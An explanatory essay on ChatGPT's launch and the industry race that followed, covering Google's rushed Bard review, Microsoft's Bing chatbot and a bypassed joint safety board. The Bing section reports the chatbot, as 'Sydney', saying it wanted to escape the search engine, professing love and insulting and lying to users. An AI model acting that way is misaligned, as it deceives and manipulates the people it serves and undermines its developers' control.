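# ChatGPT's launch, the race that followed, and whether releases should be reviewed for their effects on competitors and society

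## ChatGPT's release and the question it raises about launch decisions

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that holds a typed conversation with its user. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it to the public on 30 November 2022. It was free to use, and OpenAI called the launch a "research preview", its term for a public release presented as an experiment to gather feedback. The company expected modest interest, but a million people tried the chatbot within five days. By the following March, Microsoft and Google had both released their own chatbots to the public.

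Companies check AI systems before launch, mostly for problems with the system itself, such as helping someone write malware or stating falsehoods with confidence. OpenAI checked ChatGPT in this way and found little that was new. Much of what followed came from decisions that rivals, investors and schools made after seeing how many people wanted such a product. There is still no agreement on whether anyone should weigh those reactions before a launch, or who should do it.

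### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT was built on a large language model, a neural network that learns from a vast body of text which words are likely to come next. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that the model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. A model trained only this way continues a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. OpenAI changed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would like them. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to favour answers that scored highly.

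Little in ChatGPT was new. OpenAI had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, a model it released to programmers in January 2022 through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to a model). *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) interviews four of the people who built the chatbot. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that the models' scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed, but ChatGPT was easier to use. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* also covers davinci-003, a sibling model for developers that OpenAI had likewise tuned with human feedback. ChatGPT added some conversational training data, a chat window and free access.

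OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, could change its answer when the user rephrased a question, and at times complied with harmful requests despite a filter. "It couldn't even do arithmetic", Liam Fedus, one of its builders, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI justified releasing it anyway as "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive systems early so that the developer and society learn from their use. Users could report bad answers, and a feedback contest offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits.

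### The field in late 2022

Other companies had comparable systems but had not released them to the general public. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had recently described Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback. Sparrow could search the internet, which ChatGPT could not. DeepMind decided not to release it for security reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, while Google was letting people try LaMDA only in a test environment. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, had an unreleased chatbot called Claude.

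Companies that had released similar models had little success. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot flopped, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that OpenAI's staff were well aware of both failures, and that some doubted a chatbot built on a two-year-old model would interest anybody. So several companies could already build something like ChatGPT, but recent releases suggested that launching it would embarrass the company or attract little interest.

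According to Roose, OpenAI executives told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks, although GPT-4, a much stronger model, was nearly ready for release in early 2023. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they reasoned that feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports a less strategic explanation from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He said that early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about, that attempts to build expert chatbots for particular professions had run into trouble, and that releasing the general one to the public was close to a last resort. The two accounts may both be true. The board learned of the launch on Twitter, according to its former member Helen Toner, who is quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch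 on Twitter*.

### How far the spread outran expectations

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that the blogger Willison (2023) reproduced; many other employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. The actual number of users was at least ten times the highest guess. In January 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything", Kahn reported.

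The number of people who used ChatGPT in the following weeks is less certain than most retellings suggest. The investment bank UBS estimated 57 million users by the end of December (ITIF, *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's*, 2023). For January, it estimated 100 million monthly users and about 13 million visitors a day, based on data from Similarweb, an outside firm that measures web traffic. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) compares this with the nine months TikTok took to reach 100 million users and the two and a half years Instagram took. But Roose, citing two people with knowledge of the company's figures, reported more than 30 million users after two months and roughly five million visits a day.

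In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a blog note on Roose's article, Willison thought the lower number much more reliable, because Similarweb extrapolates from information that some browser extensions collect. OpenAI's own count also makes 100 million monthly users in January look generous, since it reached 100 million weekly users only in November 2023, according to the history of its disclosures in GeekPark's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a Chinese retrospective. The UBS estimate could still be right, because a monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly one. The argument about launch decisions is the same with either number, as even 30 million was far beyond what OpenAI had planned for. By September 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users.

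### Two ways for a release to do harm

A *model hazard* is harm that comes from what a model can do or say, such as help with a cyberattack. An *ecosystem effect* is harm or benefit that a release causes through the reactions of rivals, investors, users and institutions. When ChatGPT produced malware code on request, that was a model hazard. When New York City's schools banned it, or when money poured into competing start-ups, those were ecosystem effects, and they would have occurred even if every answer had been harmless and correct. (The schools' worry was homework, where a good answer is worse than a bad one.)

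A *launch review* is the set of checks on a finished AI system before its release, and the decision whether to release it. ChatGPT had one, in which staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, trusted users had early access, and the team ran what Schulman called limited evaluations of whether it was more factual and safer than earlier models. OpenAI judged the risk by comparison with those models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs they found, and that the risk "felt fine" because GPT-3.5 was already in use.

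That standard is reasonable. If one model is already available and a second is no more dangerous, releasing the second adds little danger. But the comparison assumes that the number and type of users stay the same. A fault is more serious when tens of millions of people encounter it in a chat window than when programmers encounter it through an API, and Agarwal herself said that ChatGPT's popularity had turned known issues into critical ones. Wider use multiplies this hazard, but it still comes from the model. The comparison also leaves out rivals' reactions, which need not depend on any gain in capability. A competitor that sees millions of people sign up in a few weeks learns that there is demand, whether or not the model is any better than last year's.

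An *ecosystem-level launch review* would be a launch review that also weighs ecosystem effects. No scheme of that name exists. The economic case for it begins with the *externality*, a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it. OpenAI paid ChatGPT's computing bill and gained users, feedback and a stronger position with investors. If another company cut its testing short to catch up, any resulting harm would fall mostly on that company's users and the public. Competitors could also benefit, because someone who learned from ChatGPT what chatbots were good for might go on to pay one of them. Some ecosystem effects are not externalities, such as investors' enthusiasm, which benefited OpenAI directly. But a company that counts only its own gains and losses will leave externalities out.

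### Accident, misuse and structure

People usually divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system for unethical, usually malicious, ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out a great deal, because both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people act, or when the situation pushes people into risky choices about the technology. As an example, they cite some historians' view that Europe's railways helped bring on the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. This was neither an accident nor misuse in the usual sense, since the trains worked as intended and nobody used them maliciously.

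Ecosystem effects belong under structural risk, and ChatGPT's release both added to competitive pressure and was partly a response to it. The release made delay look riskier for other developers, and OpenAI chose to launch partly because its executives feared that someone else would go first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to illustrate this kind of pressure inside a company. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, a cause that an examination of the vision software alone would have missed.

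Sorting ecosystem effects this way complicates the case for launch review. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if a single actor behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. If the assumption held in late 2022, stopping ChatGPT would only have delayed the same effect by some months, until another company released a chatbot. A review that bound only one company would then be nearly pointless, and only rules that covered all the competitors would help. But the assumption is about "many situations", not all, and it would take evidence to show whether it applies to ChatGPT's launch.

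Calling a problem "structural" can also excuse people too easily. The researcher Rohin Shah remarked in a comment on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk on the forum LessWrong, that the term suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. But particular people decide to launch a product. Even if competition put heavy pressure on OpenAI, one can still ask what its executives owed to people outside the company.

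### An unremarkable model and a large reaction

The case is hard because ChatGPT's model was ordinary. Developers had long had access to its close relatives, and it was weaker than GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. According to GeekPark's summary of measurements by the evaluation group METR, GPT-4 could handle only tasks that take a human expert about four minutes, whereas the leading models of late 2026 can complete work that would take an expert tens of hours. A rule that required approval for dangerous new capabilities would very probably have let ChatGPT through, and rightly so by that standard.

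Yet the industry behaved differently afterwards. Capelouto (2023), in *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, described an "arms race" among technology giants to release competing bots. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* says more cautiously that the release "probably pushed others to deployment". The worry is about a *race*, meaning competition in which each developer releases or builds sooner, or tests less, because it expects rivals to do so. ChatGPT surely caused some of the later hurry, though how much is open to argument.

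It is not obvious whose job it was to consider the launch's wider effects. The staff who tested ChatGPT compared one model with another, as their task required. The board did not know that a launch was coming, and no public authority in the United States had to approve a chatbot. A reviewer who did consider wider effects would have had to rely on forecasts that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. That is a serious objection to any review that depends on predicting how the world will respond to a product. The objection is weaker here because OpenAI's executives were already thinking about competitors when they chose the date. They believed that rivals might be close to launching and that it mattered who came first. That gave them grounds to expect rivals to hurry in response, even without predicting that a million people would sign up in five days.

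## Google's response: the "code red" and the path to Bard

### LaMDA before ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) at its developer conference in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released. Google had trained LaMDA on conversations so that it could follow a discussion as the topic changed. In the demonstration, it held one conversation as Pluto and another as a paper aeroplane. According to Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021), Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the model was still in research, though staff were already using it internally.

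Google then gave the public limited access to LaMDA. In 2022 it introduced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying experimental AI, and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. In announcing the app's New Zealand launch, Google (2022) described its contents as a rotating set of demos, not finished products. Gizmodo noted that Google confined users to structured scenarios, so they could not talk to LaMDA about whatever they liked. Restricting people to set tasks gives them few ways to make a model misbehave, but also few ways to discover what it is good for. Millions of people discovered uses for ChatGPT by typing their own requests into its empty text box.

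Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, defended this policy to the Associated Press four weeks before ChatGPT's launch. O'Brien (2023) quotes him in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* as saying that Google did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", and that at that stage it would not "be responsible for us to be the people driving that". Axios reported that Marian Croak, who headed Google's centre for responsible AI, also warned that the technology could be "very destructive" if the company got it wrong.

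Ghahramani's second remark seems to be partly an objection to going first. That objection was much weaker after 30 November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but his worry about uncontrolled mass use should have been just as strong after the launch.

Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Wrong answers are a problem for a search engine, and O'Brien pointed out that chatbots had clearer benefits for Microsoft, which sells workplace software, than for Google, which depends on search advertising. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether holding back LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that the company had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC's account.

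A company that holds a product back to protect its own reputation will weigh that harm to itself against the harm of falling behind. A rival's success makes falling behind more harmful to the company without making the product any safer. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired after he published conversations with LaMDA and called it sentient, predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if ChatGPT or another product became a real threat.

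### The "code red"

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in The New York Times article *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that Google's management had declared a "code red", a company-wide alarm about the threat to search. Citing internal memos and audio, they reported that Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups, a passage that ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* also quotes. From then until a conference in May, Google reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Some of the staff who normally look for ways a product could hurt people were therefore helping to release products.

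Pichai later objected to the phrase. "I did not issue a code red", he said in a 2023 interview, though he allowed that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. In the same interview he confirmed that he was urging teams to move fast on language models, Search Engine Journal reported. His denial corrects retellings that put the words in his mouth, but it leaves the original story intact, since Grant and Metz had attributed the alarm to "management". (The phrase has since changed sides: Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in December 2025 over Google's Gemini 3, according to Goldman (2025).)

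Pichai also called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019 but still sat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. They met executives in December to review the AI strategy, according to unnamed people who knew about the meetings, cited by Grant (2023) in the New York Times article *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight*. Tabahriti credits the same newspaper in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Grant also saw a slide presentation with a plan to unveil more than 20 AI products during 2023.

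According to a memo that CNBC saw in January, managers had asked the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing Apprentice Bard* (2023) quotes the memo: "In the short term, it takes precedence over other projects". Managers also told some employees to stop attending unrelated meetings. Staff were by then testing Apprentice Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA that Engadget's *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot* said looked and worked much like ChatGPT. Google would not confirm to O'Brien that a public chatbot was on the way. Its spokesperson Lily Lin said the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe".

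*Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI* (Dave and Pardes, Wired, 2025) reports that Google gave Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the project, 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, starting in December 2022. Hsiao told Wired that the company had wanted "quality over speed, but fast", a phrase Quartz repeated. This evidence is weaker than the memo because it comes from interviews with more than 50 current and former employees over two years later. The dates are consistent with the deadline, though, since Bard opened to the public on 21 March 2023, 100 days after 11 December.

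### The "green lane" and the reviewers' objections

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, including commitments on safety and unfair bias, and a group called Responsible Innovation assessed new products against them. The slide presentation that Grant described in January 2023 listed three changes to such reviews. A "green lane" would press the staff who check that products are fair and ethical to speed up their approvals. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct some reviews of their own work. The company would also "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release.

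The third change went furthest because "recalibrate" meant changing the standard, while a faster review can apply the same standard in less time. According to Grant, the presentation set a high bar for the planned search chatbot, prioritizing accuracy and safety. The bar was lower for other products, where Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output without promising to prevent it. The main risks it listed were copyright, privacy and antitrust. Antitrust concerns competition, but here it was a legal risk to Google. Grant reported nothing from the slides about whether Google's haste might make other developers hurry too.

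The best source for what Google's managers told reviewers is Alba and Love's (2023) Bloomberg article, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*. Google gave products a readiness score in several categories. At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led Responsible Innovation, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary for speed. Child safety still required 100%, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, a product might not need 99% and could perhaps launch with 80 or 85%. Gennai's figures were a rough illustration, and no published rule contains them. But within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, she was telling reviewers that a product could pass with a lower score than before.

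In March, two members of Gennai's group concluded that Bard was not ready and recommended against releasing it, according to the New York Times report *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023). Unnamed people familiar with the process said that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Gennai said on the record that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch with further training, guardrails and disclaimers.

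Both sides agree that Gennai edited the assessment, but they disagree about whether her edits made it milder. The document would settle this, but it is not public. Gennai also gave The New York Times an explanation that matters more for launch reviews in general. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Under that rule, they could describe dangers, but someone else made the decision. Google's label "experiment" served a similar purpose to OpenAI's "research preview" for ChatGPT, but it also limited what Google's reviewers could recommend. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders had expected the public to forgive the faults of a product labeled an experiment. This is the least certain part of the story, because it is a claim about motive from anonymous sources.

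In a February memo, Pichai asked staff to spend two to four hours each to "pressure test" Bard, VKTR reported. Eventually, 80,000 employees helped with testing, according to Business Today's *'Things can go wrong'* (2023). One tester called Bard "a pathological liar", and another wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Alba and Love collected these comments from internal messages and from 18 current and former employees, who said that the company mostly ignored such feedback. 9to5Google repeated this claim. Testers also reported that Bard gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving.

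The messages are good evidence that some employees objected strongly, but not of how often Bard failed, since even a good product would get some furious reviews from 80,000 testers. Other employees thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors, as InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”* also mentions. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. The number of testers matters less than whether any result could have stopped the launch, and according to Gennai, the review group could not stop it.

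### The announcement and the telescope

Pichai announced Bard in a blog post on Monday, 6 February 2023. Google opened it only to "trusted testers" and promised wider access in the coming weeks. The post appeared one day before Microsoft presented its new version of Bing, and Search Engine Land described it as rushed. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Catch-Up Reveals*, thought the timing was surely no coincidence, though he also greeted the news with "It's about time". By 3 February, Google had already invited journalists to an event about AI in search on the 8th, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), so the post came two days before Google was due to present its plans anyway. Google seems to have moved early to get ahead of Microsoft, although no document shows that Microsoft's date decided the timing.

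Google's promotional material showed Bard answering a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. One of its suggestions was that the telescope took the very first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004 (Fortune, 2023), and the Webb telescope was not launched until the end of 2021. Language models often make mistakes of this kind, but Google had picked this answer for an advertisement, and apparently nobody had checked it.

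Reuters reported the error on 8 February, the day of Google's event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by about 8% that day, which took roughly $100 billion off the company's value.

### Haste or lateness

The one-day fall in Alphabet's share price doesn't show how much Bard's mistake mattered, because within two days investors had also seen Microsoft's new Bing and watched a presentation in Paris that left open when Bard would reach the main search engine. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Reuters two connected reasons for the fall: Google had been asleep when it should have been putting its AI into search, and its scramble to catch up had then led to a rushed announcement with an embarrassing error.

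Fortune (2023) reported that some Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched", while outsiders said Google had missed its chance. Thomas Kurian, who ran Google's cloud business, responded to the outsiders' criticism at a staff meeting, saying in leaked audio that this was "the very first minute of a new game".

Lateness probably explains more of the money. A mistake about a telescope costs Google next to nothing in itself, and ChatGPT made similar mistakes constantly while investors were pouring money into OpenAI. The error could be worth $100 billion only as a sign of something larger, such as doubt about whether Google could defend its search business. On this reading haste supplied the bad news, and the fear of being late made it expensive. (The fear may have been excessive. A week earlier Dexter Thillien of the Economist Intelligence Unit had told O'Brien that ChatGPT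 was too inaccurate, too dated and too costly to run to seriously threaten Google's search business. And the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) cites testimony from a Google executive that searches in the United States had risen by 1.5 to 2% since the company added AI-written overviews to its results.)

The two explanations, haste and lateness, call for opposite remedies. Google's managers could have used the fall to argue either for more checking before making public statements or for launching sooner. They asked staff for more testing and still opened Bard to the public six weeks later.

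### The opening in March

On 21 March Google began giving the public access to Bard, at first only to selected users in the United States and Britain. The Department of Justice's filing, citing Pichai's testimony, dates Bard's release to February, about three months after ChatGPT's, but that is when Google announced it. Public access came almost four months after ChatGPT's launch, which was still quick for a company that had restricted LaMDA to structured demos for most of 2022.

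This was a staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few people first and widens it in steps. ChatGPT's public launch had been less gradual. Google also chose a small version of LaMDA. Pichai compared putting it up against rival chatbots to racing a "souped-up Civic" against real sports cars, and said the company wanted to learn what people would ask before it improved the model. The Decoder noted that a small model is also much cheaper to run, so the choice was both cautious and economical.

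When Google first presented LaMDA in 2021, it warned that such a model could repeat misleading information. On the day Bard opened to the public, Pichai told employees in a memo that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023). Almost four weeks later, in April 2023, he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that false but plausible answers were "expected" from these systems and that nobody in the field had solved the problem.

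## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the releases that followed

Microsoft had little to lose in search from a chatbot that made mistakes, while Google had a lot. Google held about 93% of the search market in early 2023 and Microsoft's Bing slightly over 3%, according to Statcounter figures cited in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023). Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer and exclusive cloud provider. It had invested about $3 billion since 2019 and announced a further $10 billion deal in January 2023. It could therefore put OpenAI's newest model into Bing before the public had heard of the model.

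### A cheap attack on Google's income

On a call with investors the day it launched the new Bing, Microsoft estimated that advertisers had spent over half a trillion dollars online in 2022, about 40% of it on search (*New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). Each percentage point of the search advertising market was therefore worth about $2 billion in revenue. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, called Microsoft "a very small share player". A chatbot's answer costs more to produce than a page of links, but Hood argued that every extra user would still add to profit, and that Microsoft's other AI products ran on the same computing platform anyway.

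For Google, the extra cost would fall on searches it already handled. An analyst on the call mentioned an estimate of a couple of cents per chatbot answer and a figure of ten billion searches a day worldwide. At two cents each, using a chatbot for all of them would cost $200 million a day. If those searches are divided roughly according to Statcounter's shares, Google would pay about $186 million of that and Microsoft about $6 million. Nobody expected a chatbot to answer every search, and the cost per answer was likely to fall, but Google would still pay far more than Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that the gross margin of search, the share of revenue left after direct costs, would "drop forever", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google's search dominance with AI-powered Bing* (2023). A lower margin would hurt Google far more, since search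 was its main business.

Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would come out and show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He was partly showing off for the press, and Google had already announced Bard by then. Still, a reviewer assessing whether the new Bing might provoke a competitor could have learned from Nadella that he wanted it to.

Microsoft's challenge to Google gained it little of the search market. Nadella admitted at Google's antitrust trial in October 2023 that even ChatGPT had not helped Bing's share (Naishadham, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*, 2023). He later attributed the challenge to "exuberance" (quoted in The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*, 2023).

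### The launch and "Sydney"

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft presented the new Bing to nearly 100 journalists and analysts at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, Oreskovic (2023) reported in *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft's OpenAI-powered search*. Bass (2023) wrote that day that the company hoped to gain ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers. The chatbot combined an OpenAI model with Bing's search engine, which gave it current information that ChatGPT lacked. Microsoft told investors that the model was more powerful than ChatGPT but did not name it.

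Microsoft released the Bing chatbot in short stages, admitting people from a waiting list and planning to reach millions within weeks. After seven days it had testers in more than 169 countries, and 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, according to Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge*.

Some testers held much longer conversations than Microsoft had expected, and the chatbot's behaviour changed. According to Fortune (2023), it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him and he was "not happily married". "Sydney" was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. Business Today (2023) reported that it insulted and lied to other users and claimed to identify its enemies. These conversations are good evidence that Microsoft couldn't reliably control what its product would write to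 users, but poor evidence that the program wanted anything, since a language model can produce a character's lines without having the character's wishes.

Microsoft gave its own explanation on 15 February, the evening before Roose's column appeared. It said trouble tended to start in conversations of 15 or more questions. A very long exchange could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not run into it.

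Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of a question and its answer, and soon raised the limit to six. It then added a counter showing users how many turns they had used, let them choose between precise, balanced and creative answers, and said it had fixed some behaviour that made the chatbot seem defensive. The turn limit was a crude remedy because it prevented the long conversations in which the fault appeared but did not fix the fault itself. According to Business Today, Microsoft needed several months of work before it could allow long conversations again without such outbursts.

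Microsoft argued that no laboratory test could have replaced public use. "You have to get it out and test it with people", Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The argument has some merit, since few paid testers would talk to a search engine for two hours, as some users did. But Microsoft had already run a much smaller trial in India in November 2022, and users there had complained of similar behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that the trial also included Indonesia. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first, although transparency was one of the company's own principles for responsible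 AI.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The same day, Mehdi confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, which GeekWire said people had largely assumed. The public had therefore encountered GPT-4 as "Sydney" well before OpenAI published its account of the model's risks. By 16 March Microsoft had opened the chatbot to everyone, Fortune reported. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the dangers of launching a chatbot on the unreleased model, and that Microsoft went ahead.

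### The test in India and the joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board meant to catch problems of this kind. Microsoft has said that the board reviews models before their first release if they pass agreed capability thresholds, and that the two companies established its processes in 2021. They used it to review GPT-4, among other models.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April after working on its governance, alleged that Microsoft had bypassed this review. He told Roose (2024) that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing in India a version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He said the safety board had not approved the test, learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

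Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw said Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

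The admission firmly supports the central allegation, although Kokotajlo had heard it second-hand. It does not show what the board did when it found out. An approval given after a test has begun can still be a real check if the reviewers are prepared to stop the test. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the reviewers had not been prepared to do that: "It just was kind of completely ignored", he told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. According to the same passage, Sam Altman never mentioned the missed review to OpenAI's board of directors during many hours of briefing, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard of it from an employee who took her aside.

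Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the incident in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent, because the company needed to know that people reliably followed its safety processes before the technology became more powerful. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) also counts the Indian release among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), so the verdict is little evidence about the test.

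Microsoft was testing a chatbot for Bing in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. ChatGPT's success therefore cannot explain why Microsoft skipped a review for the test, or why it decided to build the chatbot. It may have made the launch earlier or grander.

### Releases by other developers

*Big Tech Muscles In* (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest account of how other companies reacted. This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers, and on internal documents and recordings. It found that before ChatGPT, fears of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed the large technology companies down. Afterwards, the companies gave those fears less weight and made turning AI into products their priority. Worries about safety "were not ignored, but they were shunted aside".

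*Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023) describes how Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, made his staff rewrite a presentation on product safety shortly before Christmas 2022. Pichai had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, and Walker had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives, to give up its usual caution. The pressure to move quickly had reached the top level of review, above the staff whose assessments of Bard caused so much argument.

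Weise and colleagues write that the same thing happened at "other tech giants". Their account draws on many interviews, so it is good evidence of a general change in priorities. It is weaker evidence about any particular launch, because a company can change its priorities and still release a model on the date it had planned. The table therefore separates releases for which there is evidence about the date or the checks from those linked to ChatGPT only by their timing.

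| Date | Release | Evidence that ChatGPT moved the date or the checks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | YouChat, from the search start-up You.com | Timing only. |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Unclear for the date, as testing began before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI reportedly warned against haste. |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta's Llama, for approved researchers | Timing only. Meta had shared an earlier model, OPT, with researchers in May 2022. |
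| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic's Claude | Some evidence for the date. Anthropic had held Claude back, and said it began releasing it once the gap with public systems had narrowed. |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu's Ernie Bot, by invitation | Some evidence for the date. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called it imperfect and cited market demand. General access followed in August, after government approval. |
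| 21 March 2023 | Google's Bard | Strong evidence for both, from internal memos and staff accounts. |
| April 2023 | Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen | Timing only. |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, free for most commercial uses | Timing, plus the general change that Weise and colleagues describe. |
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B, from the French start-up Mistral AI | Timing only. The company was itself founded in 2023. |
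| November 2023 | xAI's Grok | Evidence for the project, not the date. Musk had presented his plans as an alternative to ChatGPT. |
| 28 November 2023 | Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses | Timing only. |
| 6 December 2023 | Google's Gemini | Timing, plus Google's merger of its two AI laboratories in April to speed up its work. |

Bard is the only release for which there is good evidence that ChatGPT changed both the timing of the launch and the standards the product had to meet first. This may partly be because Google was easier to report on. Many of its employees were willing to talk, and its formal review process left documents behind, whereas a start-up can loosen its standards in an unrecorded conversation. "Timing only" means that the case is unproven, and some of those releases may well have been hurried.

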